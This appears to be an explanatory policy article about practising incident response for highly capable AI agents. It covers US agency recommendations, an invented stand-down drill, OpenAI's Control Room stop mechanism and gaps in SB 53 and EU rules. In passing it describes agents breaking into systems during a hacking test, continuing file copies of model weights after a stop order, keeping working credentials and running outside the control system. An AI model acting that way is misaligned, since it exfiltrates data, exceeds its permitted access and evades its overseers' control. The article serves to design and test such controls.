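On 16 October 2026, a week after OpenAI's statement, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten recommended practices for developers that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Three of these recommendations directly concern exercises. Developers should adopt a policy that sets out intended responses to defined scenarios, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. They should "run drills and simulations" to prepare for control incidents. They should also test and red-team their control measures, using both people and AI systems, before putting them into use.

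The agencies say developers should use AI systems for the red-teaming only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. This condition is sensible, since the July break-in began in a test of hacking ability, and it applies equally to a live drill that uses real agents.

The recommendation on drills is a single sentence that lists what they should cover (detection, response, recovery and reporting) but not how to run them. The list includes the restart and the call to the victim, which many exercises leave out. The table compares the recommendation with what developers have disclosed.

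| Commitment or statement | How often | Kind of exercise | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 framework | Yearly, as a recommendation | "Safety drills" | Not stated |
| OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted by Curi | Not stated | Discussion of scenarios | "Teams" |
| Z.ai's reply to the Future of Life Institute | At least one in 12 months | Live drill or simulation | Not stated |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Not stated | Drills and simulations | Not stated |

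None of the four specifies what would count as failing, so a developer could follow the sentence exactly and learn nothing. The agencies may have left this open because they expect methods to change quickly and are writing for companies of different sizes. They also treat drills of response plans as an established part of cybersecurity, on which older guidance exists.

The other practices help more, because many of them are specific enough to test. The exercises in the right-hand column are suggestions.

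| What the agencies recommend | An exercise that would test it |
|---|---|
| Responses to defined scenarios | Step through one scenario in the policy and one that it doesn't mention |
| A channel for reports from outside parties | Have a colleague at another company send a report on a Saturday, and time how long it takes to reach the on-call engineer |
| Pausing agents similar to the one that misbehaved | Give staff ten minutes to list the similar agents, then compare the list with the job scheduler |
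| Keeping logs that allow investigators to reconstruct what an agent did | Have someone who wasn't there reconstruct one hour of an agent's work |
| Notifying every party whose systems an agent exploited, even if it wasn't the final target | Add an inject in which the agent passed through a second company's server |

The first exercise matters because a policy built from defined scenarios is limited by which scenarios it lists. The policy also needs a default for events that nobody defined, such as the worked example's rule on unexplained alerts.

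National Law Review also summarises a recommendation that investigators have people verify key facts and cross-check those facts using a different model family from the one involved in the incident. METR's August investigation shows why, because its analysis relied on one of the models involved in the break-in. An organiser can test this in advance by asking which other company's model the investigators would use and whether they have permission to show it the logs.

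The practices are voluntary, and the agencies state that they aren't legal guidance. The attorney expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If she is right, a developer may one day have to say in court whether it ran drills. Almost any developer could truthfully say it did, because the agencies set no standard for a drill.

### The stand-down drill

The "stand-down drill" reported by Homeland Security News Wire has more definite pass/fail criteria. It checks whether the agents have lost access and whether they have stopped acting, and it can fail on either. Neither check depends on anyone's opinion of how the session went.

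In an invented example, a developer runs 40 agents on harmless tasks in a test cluster, and at 10:00 an engineer orders them to stop. Within a minute, all the models have stopped producing text. At 10:04 an observer notices that a file copy one agent started earlier is still running. At 10:10 staff try the agents' 12 credentials and find that two still open a database. A tabletop discussion would have missed both problems, because the engineer would have said "I stop the agents" and cited the right clause, and the facilitator would have moved on to the next inject.

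Staff should record whether the agents stop when told to separately from whether they lose access. If all 40 agents stop, that shows only that they complied during this drill. The plan has to work when an agent doesn't comply, so staff should cut access anyway and test whether the cut holds.

OpenAI has since built a tool, Control Room, that such a drill could test. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language news report, describes how it works. Before a model produces output for a research task, the software that runs it requests permission from Control Room. Once somebody stops the task, Control Room denies permission, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it is working again.

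In the worked example, 35 seconds of transfer at 200 MB a second is 7 GB, or 0.7% of the weights, while 18% is lost during the engineer's 15 minutes. Once a stop takes seconds, most of the remaining loss therefore comes from the time people need to decide. OpenAI's monitors can also trigger a stop automatically, which removes that delay when they detect the problem. People still have to decide whether to restart, so a plan with an automatic stop needs an especially clear clause on who makes that decision.

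The 35 seconds is the time a model takes to stop producing output. A file copy that is already running may need no further output from the model, so a stand-down drill should measure the time until the last action ends. The drill should also include a failure of Control Room. Blocking everything is the safer response, but it could halt a great deal of legitimate research, and staff under pressure to restore service might look for a way around it. It would be best to simulate the failure in a small part of the research cluster first.

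A stand-down drill doesn't test whether an engineer would order agents to stop based on an ambiguous alert, because everyone knows beforehand that the agents will stop. It also covers only the agents on the list, and OpenAI's list was incomplete in July. The Insider reports that OpenAI now checks continuously for models running outside Control Room. A drill could test that check by having a colleague start one harmless, unlisted agent and timing how long the security team takes to find it.

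### A duty to have a plan, and a duty to exercise it

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both appear to require developers to write plans for incidents without requiring anyone to practise them.

OpenAI designed its governance framework to meet the baseline requirements of both texts. The framework describes an incident response plan, reports to the authorities within the required deadlines, and an assessment of the framework at least once every 12 months. The assessment is a form of document review that considers whether the framework is still adequate given new laws, new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The framework doesn't mention exercises, which suggests that neither text clearly requires them.

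METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the European code, has a section on readiness for serious incidents. The template's summary lists a yearly assessment of the framework and incident reports with deadlines that depend on severity, but it doesn't list exercises.

This evidence is indirect. A company's account of its own compliance doesn't settle what the law means, and METR warns that its template may not fully follow the code. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its European framework, so the full version could include exercises.

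OpenAI's governance framework applies to models it has released, and to internal models only in some cases. A requirement to run exercises could miss the stage at which the July break-in began if it had the same scope. The US agencies wrote their practices for training and evaluation, which is the better place for such a requirement to start.

If a law binds developers to whatever they publish, a company that promises a yearly drill in its policy takes on a risk that a competitor avoids by promising nothing. The company's lawyers will probably prefer wording such as "may conduct" and "as appropriate". A law requiring every large developer to run drills would remove that disadvantage.

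Requiring exercises could also lead developers to hold them only for the record, like the official reports that Birkland describes. If a rule counts exercises, developers have a reason to choose easy ones. A regulator could instead require one unannounced live drill a year and have developers report how many minutes passed between the first alert and the agents' last action, and how many credentials still worked afterwards. Developers would then be tempted to drill on their smallest and best-organized system, so the regulator should choose the workload and the time.
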